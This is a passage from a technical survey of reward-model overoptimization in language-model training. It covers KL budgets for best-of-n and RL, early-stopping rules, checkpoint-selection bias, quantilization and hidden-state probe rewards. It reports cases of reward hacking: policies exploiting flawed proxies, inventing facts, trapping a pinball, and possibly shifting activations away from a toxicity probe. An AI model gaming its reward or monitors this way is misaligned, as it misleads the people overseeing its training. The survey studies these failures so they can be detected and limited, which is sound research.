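| KL at the peak (nats) | 6.25 | 54.6 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| Gold score at half that KL | 1.14 | 1.41 |
| Gold score at twice that KL | 1.04 | 1.37 |

Both peaks are fairly flat. With best-of-n, using half the ideal KL loses 9% of the peak gain, and using twice the ideal KL loses 17%. For reinforcement learning, the losses are 5% and 8%. These percentages hold for every α and β because changing the coefficients doesn't change the shape of either curve. Since overshooting loses more than undershooting, a designer who is unsure where the peak lies should aim low. With best-of-n, this also saves a lot of computing power. In the example, the peak is at n ≈ 1,400, while half the KL takes only 61 samples.

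The peak's location is much harder to predict for reinforcement learning, because α/β appears in an exponent. If β were 0.18 instead of 0.2, the best KL would rise from 6.25 to 7.7 nats for best-of-n, but from 55 to 106 for reinforcement learning.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look very different. Gao and colleagues give the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. A person would surely prefer the sponge to the pothole, so the gold model also makes mistakes. The experiment measures only how far a proxy drifts from the model that labelled its training data, not any further gap between those labels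 and what people want.

### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in gold score, and its gold score started to fall at a much higher KL. Best-of-n draws every candidate from the starting model, whereas each reinforcement learning update starts from the policy produced by the previous one. Gao and colleagues found that KL in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as one would expect if each update moves the policy a similar distance in a similar direction. As noted earlier, some of this movement affects neither score. In the invented example, best-of-n reaches a gold score of 1.25 at 6.25 nats, while reinforcement learning needs about 13.6 nats.

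The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n, but it later peaked at a higher gold score. A KL limit taken from a best-of-n experiment would therefore stop reinforcement learning much too soon.

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with KL penalties of several sizes. In their setup, the gold score at a given KL was the same whatever the penalty. The penalty only made the policy settle at a lower KL, because a policy stops moving once the penalty for an extra nat exceeds the proxy score it would gain. The effect was therefore like stopping the training early. Penalized runs did reach a higher proxy score at the same KL, which made them look better than they were. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their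 training settings.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, saw a similar effect in models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They trained for 600 steps, with a moderate KL penalty of 0.005 in the main runs, and used the average score from two larger reward models as the true reward, or gold score. In the run they describe in most detail, the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. With a penalty one-fifth as large, it fell by 0.067 standard deviations after its peak.

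But a model's behaviour can change seriously while its gold score stays flat. Wang and colleagues asked the trained models about studies, laws and companies that don't exist. Models trained against one proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% to 95% before training. Models trained against another proxy did this far less, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. A stopping rule based on the average gold score would have missed both problems, so a held-out test should check for the specific failures that the designers fear.

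### More data, larger models and fresh proxies

The best budget depends on the quality of the proxy, which improves with more training data. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but repeating the same data four times didn't. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, 42% of the gain in proxy score under best-of-64 had no matching gain in gold score when the proxy was trained on 5,000 pairs. With 80,000 pairs, this share fell to 17%.

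Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the KL budget should grow with the data. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL budget of K, learning from M comparisons, can then raise the true reward by at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The limit in K is the one that Mroueh's bound already implies. The limit in M arises because the comparisons cover only so many answers, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), more KL can't raise the ceiling. If p were 0.01, that point would be about 4.1 nats for 3,000 comparisons and 8.7 nats for 300,000. Nobody knows p for a real language model, so the formula is a guide to how the budget should grow and can't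 supply its value.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they searched values of n up to 8,192 for the highest gold score. This peak score rose almost linearly with √(ln M), and the fit stayed good when they randomly flipped a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well as its square root. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the general finding that each doubling of the data helps less than the one before.

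Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, so the larger policy did not need a smaller budget. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization.

Developers can also train a new proxy on the policy's latest outputs and continue optimizing against it. Gao and colleagues calculate that k such rounds would add β·d·ln k to the gold score at distance d if α and β stayed the same in every round. In the invented example, two rounds would double both the distance at the peak and the gold score there. This prediction seems optimistic because easy improvements tend to come first, and the researchers did not test it.

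A proxy's accuracy on held-out data does not reliably predict how well it will withstand optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on existing stories, but the models trained with them reached lower peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. With 4-billion-parameter models, the gold rating peaked at 803 under the reasoning judge and fell to 501 by step 460, while it peaked at 961 under the judge that answered at once. The gold judge also answered without reasoning, which may have favoured judges of the same kind, and a smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

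### Early stopping and the cost of its labels

In practice, early stopping has five steps:

1. Save the model's weights at regular intervals.
2. Generate answers to a fixed set of held-out prompts with each saved checkpoint.
3. Label those answers for true reward.
4. Stop when the labels meet a rule chosen in advance, and keep the checkpoint with the highest average.
5. Measure that checkpoint again on fresh prompts.

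A training run has to save the model's weights each time it tests the model. The training script that Raychev and colleagues describe generated test stories every 10 steps but saved the weights only every 50, so the best version they observed may not have been saved.

Neither the training reward nor a fixed number of steps can replace the labels. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose training reward held steady at 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares models trained on mathematics with clean labels and with entirely wrong ones. The run with clean labels improved until about step 600, while the run with wrong labels peaked near step 200 and then got worse. A step limit tuned on the clean run would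 have stopped the other about 400 steps too late.

The labels need to be numerous, because differences between checkpoints are often small. If a checkpoint answers about half of its prompts correctly, 1,100 labels give a standard error of

√(0.5 · 0.5 / 1,100) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many labels.

Picking the checkpoint with the best measured score biases its estimate upward. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and we measure each one independently with 1,100 labels. The largest of ten independent normal errors is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the winning checkpoint will look about 2.3 points better than it is, even with 11,000 labels in total.

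Choosing a checkpoint is best-of-ten selection with measured accuracy as the proxy score, so the rule for normal noise from the first section applies. If the checkpoints' true accuracies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same as the noise, the winner will appear 3.3 points above average, and half of that lead will be real. The choice is still worth making, but the winner needs a fresh measurement before anyone reports its accuracy.

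Using the same prompts for every checkpoint makes the comparison more precise. If two checkpoints differ in correctness on only 10% of the prompts, the standard error of the difference between them falls from 2.1 points to about 1, and the bias from picking the best of ten also falls to about 1 point. The number of labels needed stays the same, because every checkpoint generates new answers. Labels cost almost nothing with an exact checker, but 11,000 labels from human judges can cost more than the training run.

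### Rules for when to stop

A common early-stopping rule is to stop training after a set number of evaluations without a new best result. *Critical-State RL* (2026) tests this rule in a toy model where the proxy score is 1 − e^(−θ) and the true reward is the proxy score minus 0.15θ. Training raises θ. The true reward peaks at 0.565 around step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60. With slightly noisy measurements and a limit of four evaluations without a new best, stopping based on the true reward gave an average true reward of 0.560, and stopping based on the proxy gave 0.547.

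The proxy did almost as well here because it levels off, so its remaining gains soon become too small to distinguish from noise and the rule takes effect. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score kept rising long after the gold score had started to fall, so the same rule would have stopped much too late.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) proposes stopping a training run when a held-out score falls twice in a row. In a simulation of a shared computing cluster, 60% of the reinforcement-learning runs eventually overoptimized and the rest kept improving. The rule caught 99% of the overoptimizing runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the improving ones. Stopping every run halfway wrongly ended 65% of the improving runs. Stopping runs when their training loss levelled off caught only 38% of the overoptimizing ones.

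These figures depend on the curves the researchers built into the simulation, in which healthy runs keep improving. A real run may level off, and chance alone then produces many falls. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the chance of at least two falls in a row is 77%. A rule that requires three in a row reduces the chance to 23% but detects a real decline later. Zhang and colleagues found that a rule requiring four falls hardly ever took effect, probably because they evaluated each run only about six times.

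When there is enough computing power, it is safer to finish the run and then choose among the saved checkpoints, because a chance drop can't end a run that would have improved.

In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared ways to choose a checkpoint without extra labels. They saved ten checkpoints from each run on mathematics problems, using models with at most about a billion parameters. Their own method picks the checkpoint with the highest recent training reward on the questions where the model was least certain. It sometimes did better than using a validation set or keeping the last checkpoint, but many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. For one model trained on grade-school problems, all the methods scored within 0.3 points of each other on a 500-question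 test. The training reward also came from checking the answers, so the study can't show whether the method would detect a proxy score that has stopped tracking the true reward.

A detector of reward hacking might also substitute for labels. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses one to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter model. The resulting model won more comparisons judged by GPT-4 than one trained to the end with a KL penalty. Designers then rely on the detector, so it needs its own test against true labels.

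Labels can also be used during training. Wang and colleagues checked a random share of answers, replacing the proxy score with the gold score and subtracting a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer by too much. They varied how often they checked while keeping the expected penalty constant. Without checks, the final model's answers beat the starting model's 66.6% of the time. This rose to 71.4% when they checked 20% of answers with a mild penalty, and to 67.2% when they checked 2% with a penalty ten times as large. They measured these win rates with two separate judge models because the gold score was used in training and so was no longer an independent test.

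### Tuning n with true-reward labels

Best-of-n sampling needs no repeated checkpoint tests, since one labelled batch is enough to compare values of n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the n at which the true reward peaks the hacking threshold. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates it from a set of outputs with both proxy scores and true rewards. It converts each proxy score to a quantile u and then finds the n at which the estimated slope of the true reward is zero:

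∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

where Q(u) is the average true reward at quantile u, as before. The factor 1 + n·ln u is positive above the quantile e^(−1/n) and negative below it. Raising n therefore moves probability from the outputs below that quantile to the outputs above it. At n = 10 the dividing line is at u = 0.905. The true reward stops rising when the outputs gaining probability are, on a weighted average, no better than those losing it.

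The true reward under best-of-n can have more than one turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it has at most one for any true reward that is bounded and never negative, but this is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 80th percentiles of the proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward is then 0.39 at n = 2, 0.03 at n = 24 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. This is consistent with the result by Gui, Shao and colleagues in the previous section, because Q itself changes direction several times in this example. A designer with a labelled batch should therefore plot the whole estimated curve instead of trusting the first n at which the slope is zero.

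They tested their approach on an existing set of 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, using a reward model trained on human preferences as the true reward. The proxies had only 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Where the true reward rose and then fell as n increased, tuning n found the peak. Tuning the temperature of soft best-of-n reached the same maximum and avoided the later fall. Some proxies disagreed with the true reward from the start, and for those it was best not to select at all.

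In a more artificial test, they used 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the proxy identical to the true reward except among its top-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. When they reversed the top 5%, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n for n of about 50 or more.

Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson sampling, which draws the number of samples at random. It takes a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result. The density ratio at quantile u is

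(μu + 1) · e^(μ(u−1)),

which is largest for the top output, at μ + 1. When the proxy scores are evenly spread, the KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of the exponentially tilted distribution with the same expected score.

Best-of-Poisson improves only slightly on best-of-n, because best-of-n is already close to optimal for win rate. It is more useful for setting a light budget. The smallest step in ordinary best-of-n is from one sample to two, but μ can take any positive value, so Best-of-Poisson can apply any amount of pressure in between.

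### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Tuning n limits selection equally for every answer. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of answers that look unlike the model's usual output, on the theory that a reward model is least reliable on such answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. An answer with a large prediction error is probably unusual, so they subtract a multiple of that error from its score.

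They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with up to 512 samples per question and an exact check of the final answer. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard covers various reasoning tasks. The table gives the accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
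|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy by 3.3 points and accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 points. On BigBench-Hard, ordinary best-of-512 chose a correct answer less than 2% of the time. This is a much steeper fall than in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and a designer who set n from the GSM8K results could not have foreseen it.

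Familiarity alone did best on the two harder sets, where using the reward model mostly made results worse. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model scored highest was long, wrong and in the wrong format, while the answer with the best combined score was short, correct and in the required format. Both findings suggest that some of the method's improvement may come from choosing answers that follow the formatting instructions. The penalty would also lower the score of an answer that is unusual because it is unusually good.

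The results depended on the small network's size and on what it was trained to predict. Larger versions predicted the activations more accurately but selected worse answers, because they also predicted the activations of unusual answers well. Training the network to predict the outputs of a random network, a standard way to detect novelty, gave at most 74.9% accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512, while training it to predict the reward model's activations gave 81.0%.

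Unlike Huang and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm, the familiarity penalty has a proof only for a simplified linear case. Even with the penalty, accuracy fell somewhat at large n on all three sets, so it doesn't replace a limit on n.

### A test of quantilization

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with deliberately flawed proxy scores. In Mountain Car, the goal is to drive quickly out of a valley to a finish line, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay upright and move forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, and the true reward subtracts from that score a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it earns points indefinitely.

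The base distribution came from people playing the games: 901 attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the attempts by proxy score and trained a network to imitate the top fraction q, with values of q down to 0.01. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the attempts and a reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the proxy.

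The reinforcement-learning agents exploited the proxy in every environment. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents in all three environments, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only at q = 0.01. In the other two environments they did somewhat worse than imitation. Most of the protection against exploiting the proxy therefore came from imitating people rather than from selecting by proxy score.

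In theory, quantilization should have worked best in Video Pinball, the only one of the three where the hidden part of the reward can never be positive and the quantilizer's guarantee applies. Carey points out that the guarantee assumes an exact quantilizer, while these networks learned from a limited sample and only approximated one. The samples were also very small at low q. The top 1% was 38 attempts in Hopper and about four games in Video Pinball.

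Hopper also had the advantage that leaning forward was correlated with better performance among the human attempts, so the attempts with the highest proxy scores had above-average true reward. Designers can check for such a correlation before they choose q by labelling a sample from the base distribution and comparing the true reward of the top fraction by proxy score with that of the rest.

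## Experiments that use a probe score only to select or only to train

In the experiments above, the proxy score came from a reward model that takes text as input or from a hand-written formula. Researchers have also tested scores computed from a language model's hidden states (the activations at each layer). Some experiments use such a score only to choose among finished answers, and others use it only as a training reward.

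### Choosing answers by their hidden states

SWIFT, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, is a linear probe that scores every token of an answer. It joins the hidden states of token t from all layers into one long vector hₜ and computes a reward rₜ and a gate gₜ:

rₜ = w·hₜ + b,

gₜ = 1/(1 + e^(−(v·hₜ + c))).

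The gate lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the token counts. The score of the whole answer is the weighted average

R = Σ gₜ·rₜ / Σ gₜ.

For example, if three tokens have rewards of 2, −4 and 1 and gates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the score is 1.27. A plain average would be −0.33, but the gate gives the token with reward −4 little weight. Guo and colleagues fit w, v, b and c by minimizing logistic loss on 6,000 questions with eight answers each, with every answer labeled correct or incorrect. They fit a separate SWIFT for each language model. For Llama-3.1-8B it has about 270,000 parameters, while the text reward models they compare it with have around 7 to 13 billion.

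The table shows the percentage of correct answers under best-of-n. MATH contains competition problems, and AQuA-RAT contains algebra word problems. Math-Shepherd and EurusRM are text reward models.

| Score | Answering model | Dataset | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 47.2 | 55.4 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| SWIFT | Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 39.0 | 49.8 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
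| SWIFT | Ministral-8B | MATH | 51.0 | 57.8 | 61.6 | 62.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 53.0 | 54.8 | 49.8 | 43.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | Ministral-8B | GSM8K | 79.6 | 84.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| EurusRM-7B | Ministral-8B | AQuA-RAT | 56.6 | 48.4 | 34.6 | 27.2 |
| EurusRM-7B, fine-tuned | Ministral-8B | AQuA-RAT | 56.6 | 71.2 | 71.8 | 71.0 |

Each test set has 500 questions, too few to distinguish small changes from chance. The fall from 54.6% to 53.6% for Llama-3.2-3B amounts to five questions, and each figure has a standard error of 2.2 points. If both values of n are tested on the same questions and the two selected answers differ in correctness on 10% of them, a one-point decline would still need about 4,000 questions to reach two standard errors.

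SWIFT's accuracy rose between n = 16 and n = 64 in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, stayed level in one and fell in one. These counts exclude a coin-flipping task on which several accuracies were already close to 100%. If SWIFT has a turning point on these tasks, it usually comes after n = 64.

Some of the text reward models did far worse. Selecting among Llama-3.2-3B's answers with Math-Shepherd reduced accuracy on GSM8K to 43.4% at n = 64, almost ten points below the accuracy without selection. On the coin-flipping task with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 62.4% at n = 4 to 15.2% at n = 64.

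SWIFT was trained on answers by the same model to the same kind of question, while Math-Shepherd was used off the shelf, so comparing them doesn't establish that hidden states resist optimization better than text. EurusRM allows a fairer comparison, because Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned it on their own datasets and on answers from their models. Before fine-tuning, the accuracy of its choices among Ministral-8B's answers to AQuA-RAT fell steadily as n grew, but afterwards it stayed close to 71%. SWIFT reached 78.0% at n = 64, but most of the protection against a decline seems to come from training on similar data.

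Math-Shepherd's results also depend heavily on which model writes the answers. On the same GSM8K questions, more samples hurt Llama-3.2-3B and helped Ministral-8B. A value of n that is safe for one base distribution may therefore be harmful for another, even with the same score and questions.

### Knowing the question and ranking the answers

Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, also stop at n = 64. Their selector is a network of about two million parameters that takes as input the hidden states at the end of each reasoning step. They train it to rank correct answers above incorrect answers to the same problem. Across four sizes of the Qwen3 model and two mathematics datasets, raising n from 8 to 64 changed accuracy by 0 to 1.2 points, with no clear decline. They suggest that accuracy on many of the sets of answers was already close to the best any selector could reach.

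A comparison with simpler rules suggests that the selector also added little. At n = 8, Li and Zhu tried rules such as taking the shortest answer or the one the model gave the highest probability. The best rule for each case, chosen with hindsight, matched or beat the trained selector in four of 16 cases and was never more than 2.4 points behind.

A probe can predict correctness well and still add little as a selector. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, 2026) fitted a linear probe to the hidden state just before a model gives its final answer to a factual question. On Qwen3-14B, the probe's probabilities were well calibrated. On familiar questions they differed from the actual share of correct answers by 1.5 points on average, compared with 17.8 points for the confidence the model stated in words. Yet when the probe was used to choose among up to 32 answers,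 it did about as well as taking the most common answer, and far worse than a perfect selector.

This is because most of the probe's accuracy came from recognizing which questions the model could answer. Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A probe that gives all answers to easy questions one score and all answers to hard questions a lower one has an overall AUROC of 0.90. It is useless for best-of-n because it gives every candidate for a question the same score. Xi and colleagues therefore also measured AUROC among answers to the same question. It was 0.65 for Qwen3-14B and 0.64 for a smaller Ministral model, below the overall AUROC on every dataset. Anyone who plans to select answers with a probe should check the within-question AUROC first.

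None of these tests is large enough to expose a rare fault at the top of a probe's ranking. If only the top 0.1% of answers were affected, best-of-64 would choose one of them 6% of the time. Researchers have tested text reward models with thousands of samples per question. Once the answers exist, running similar tests on hidden-state selectors would take almost no additional computing power.

### A more accurate probe that trained a worse policy

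Training gives a policy many more chances to find answers that a probe overrates. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to answer science questions that come with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A separate, frozen language model processes the question, the answer and one criterion, and a linear probe on its last hidden state estimates the probability that the answer meets the criterion. The reward combines these probabilities using the rubric's weights.

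Xie and colleagues trained the probe on judgements by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the main training run, 500 labelled answers were enough, and they cost about $2.43. GPT-4o also graded the finished policies on 100 reserved questions, so its rubric score serves as the true reward. They repeated the policy training with probes on frozen models of four sizes, and once with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers and the score of the policy it trained. The measure of agreement is macro-F1, which weighs met and unmet criteria equally and is 1 for a perfect match.

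| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers (macro-F1) | Rubric score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.232 |
| Probe on 0.6B model | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe on 1.7B model | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe on 4B model | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe on 8B model | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B model with written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Training against any of the judges improved the policy a great deal. In a blind comparison of 100 answers, members of the research team preferred the policy trained on the 1.7B probe in 72 cases and the starting model in 6. This training also raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a separate set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, from 33.5% to 38.8%. That is only about ten more correct answers, but it is a useful check because GPT-4o's writing preferences don't affect the score.

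Surprisingly, the 8B probe had the best agreement on fixed answers but trained the worst policy. The 95% intervals for the policies trained with the 1.7B and 8B probes, 0.573 to 0.708 and 0.432 to 0.575, barely overlap. But the intervals account only for the choice of test questions, and Xie and colleagues trained one policy per judge, so part of the gap could be chance variation in training. The 1.7B probe's smaller lead over the 4B probe and the written verdicts could easily be due to chance. The agreement figures also come from probes fitted on more labels than the probes used to train the policies.

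Accuracy on existing answers is still a weak basis for choosing a training reward. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) average five linear probes on a frozen model. They report that this average identifies the preferred response in 66.0% of benchmark comparisons with a 4-billion-parameter model and 68.1% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger version is more accurate on those fixed responses, but Xie and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that it would also train a better policy.

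### Saturated rewards

Xie and colleagues suggest that the 8B probe failed because it scored nearly every answer close to the maximum. They trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each question, four in this case, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all four rewards are the same, the comparison provides no training signal.

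The comparison covers eight groups of answers from each run at step 800. With the 8B probe, the average reward was 1.000, the typical standard deviation within a group was 0.0005, and all four answers in every group scored above 0.95. With the 1.7B probe, the average was 0.911, the standard deviation was 0.032, and only one group in eight had all its answers above 0.95.

Nearly equal rewards can be worse than equal ones, because standard GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.9990, 0.9995, 0.9995 and 1.0000 therefore produce the same update as rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The policy keeps changing at full strength, but in response to differences of a few ten-thousandths, which may be mostly noise.

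A fixed budget of training steps therefore does not guarantee a fixed amount of useful learning. One remedy is to train on the probe's raw score instead of its probability. This preserves the differences in reward between high-scoring answers but loses the protection of a bounded score.

Saturation may also be a symptom of the policy having learned to write answers that the 8B probe overrates, since the measurements come from step 800, after four passes through the training questions. GPT-4o gave this policy 0.506 on the reserved questions, about half the average reward the probe gave it in training. One of the policy's answers repeated the marker that opens the assistant's turn and received a score of zero. The 1.7B probe's average reward was also well above the rubric score, at 0.911 against 0.643. To tell whether saturation caused the poor result, we would need the same statistics from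 the start of training. Comparing the policies at a single step also can't show whether any of them had peaked earlier.

### Scoring text with a frozen model

Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, measured the spread of rewards before training. They wanted a model that writes practice tasks of the right difficulty for another model, the solver. For mathematics and coding, a task counts as useful if the solver succeeds in one, two or three of eight attempts. Running the solver on every new task is slow, so they labelled a set of tasks once and fitted a probe to predict whether a task would be useful. Their design builds on the feature rewards of Prasad and colleagues, and the probe's activations come from a frozen copy of the task-writing model.

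Because the activations come from a frozen copy, training can raise the reward only by changing what the model writes. If they came from the model being trained, training could instead add a small multiple of w to h at the layer the probe uses, while later layers learned to cancel the change. The reward would then rise even though the model wrote the same tasks as before.

A probe on a frozen copy of the model is an ordinary proxy score, a fixed function of the text, so the earlier results on tails and density ratios apply to it unchanged. Freezing doesn't stop the model from finding text that the probe overrates. Best-of-n doesn't need a separate frozen copy, because selection doesn't change the weights of the model that wrote the answers. Xie and colleagues also keep the score fixed, by putting their probe on a different model.

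Wolf and colleagues confirmed the gains by running the real solver on newly written tasks. In coding, the share of useful tasks rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for a 3-billion-parameter solver and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. In mathematics, it rose from 24.7% to 41.9% and from 16.6% to 27.9%. For a harder task, planting bugs in real software, it rose from 9.8% to 19.6% on code repositories that were not used to train the probe or the generator, but this result comes from a single run.

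The probes achieved this with a modest accuracy of 59% to 66%, averaged over useful and useless tasks, where guessing would give 50%. Using the coding probe worked better than training on the solver's actual results, which raised the share of useful tasks only to 14.0% after 30 steps and used more than twice as many solver attempts. Noise in those results may be part of the reason. If a solver has a 25% chance of solving a task, which is the middle of the target range, eight attempts will still mark the task as useless 21% of the time. A probe fitted to thousands of labels averages out much of that noise.

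The reward could also train models other than the one it came from. Wolf and colleagues kept the probe and its frozen Qwen model unchanged and used the reward to train Mistral-7B to write mathematics tasks. The share of useful tasks rose from 7.4% to 26.4%. This fits the idea that the score depends only on the text, regardless of which model wrote it.

But the tasks also became less varied. In coding for the smaller solver, the most common topic grew from 32% of tasks to 74%, and most of the new tasks were about sorting. Using the lower of two probes' scores as the reward reduced this to 69%, but the share of useful tasks then rose less, to 17.3%. A stronger KL penalty also preserved variety and lowered the gain. With a penalty coefficient of 0.02, the mathematics run collapsed completely, so the experiment used 0.1. The true reward in this experiment judges each task separately, so a designer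 who stopped training at the highest share of useful tasks would have missed the loss of variety.

Wolf and colleagues check for saturation by calculating the variance of the reward over 512 samples from the starting model. They report that this variance predicted the gains from training better than the probe's accuracy did. The evidence is thin. It comes from four probes, and the coding probes, which had the higher variance, produced larger gains only in relative terms. In percentage points, the mathematics runs gained more, 17 and 11 against 10 and 7. The variance also includes a penalty for invalid tasks, which made up a third of the starting model's coding tasks but only 3% of its mathematics tasks. The check is still worth running, since it takes almost no compute and would reveal a probe that gives every answer the same score.

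### Refitting a probe after training

Training a model on a probe's score may leave the probe unable to detect the behaviour the training was meant to reduce. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested this on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. They asked the model to reply to toxic online comments, labelled the replies with a text classifier, and trained a linear probe to predict the labels from the average activation at layer 20.

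For each of 10,000 comments, they sampled five replies from the starting model. They marked the reply with the lowest probe score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected, then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. They also trained on pairs ranked by the text classifier and on pairs ranked by the average score of ten probes.

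Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic. After training, AUROC was measured for probes that had not been used in training and for new probes fitted to the trained model's activations.

| Source of the pairs | Toxic replies | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

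The single probe used for training kept an AUROC of 0.977, so the model hadn't learned to hide toxicity from it. Wehner and Fritz were surprised that training on probe scores preserved detection better than training on the classifier. They suggest that learning to tell preferred from rejected replies favors keeping the features the probe uses.

A simpler explanation is that the probe was under little optimization pressure. It ranked only replies from the starting model, five at a time, and choosing the best of five gives a distribution with a KL divergence of at most 0.81 nats from that model. DPO can move the policy further than that, but the probe never scored the new replies during training, so the policy got no feedback about which of them would fool it. In the experiments by Xie and Wolf and their colleagues, by contrast, the probe scored fresh outputs at every step.

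The toxicity figures are also rough, because they come from one training run per method and 100 test comments. The difference between 11% and 15% is four replies. The first method had an advantage, because the classifier that measured toxicity had also ranked the pairs for that method.

Wehner and Fritz's second experiment fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss. The probe read the activations of the model being trained, so training could lower the penalty by changing those activations instead of making the replies less toxic. Reading a frozen copy's activations prevents this. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and adding the penalty reduced this only to 35%. The probes used in the penalty ended with an AUROC of 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning, while refitted probes reached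 0.957 to 0.973. We would expect this pattern if training had moved the activations slightly away from the probe's direction without making the model much less toxic, although the differences are small for a single run.

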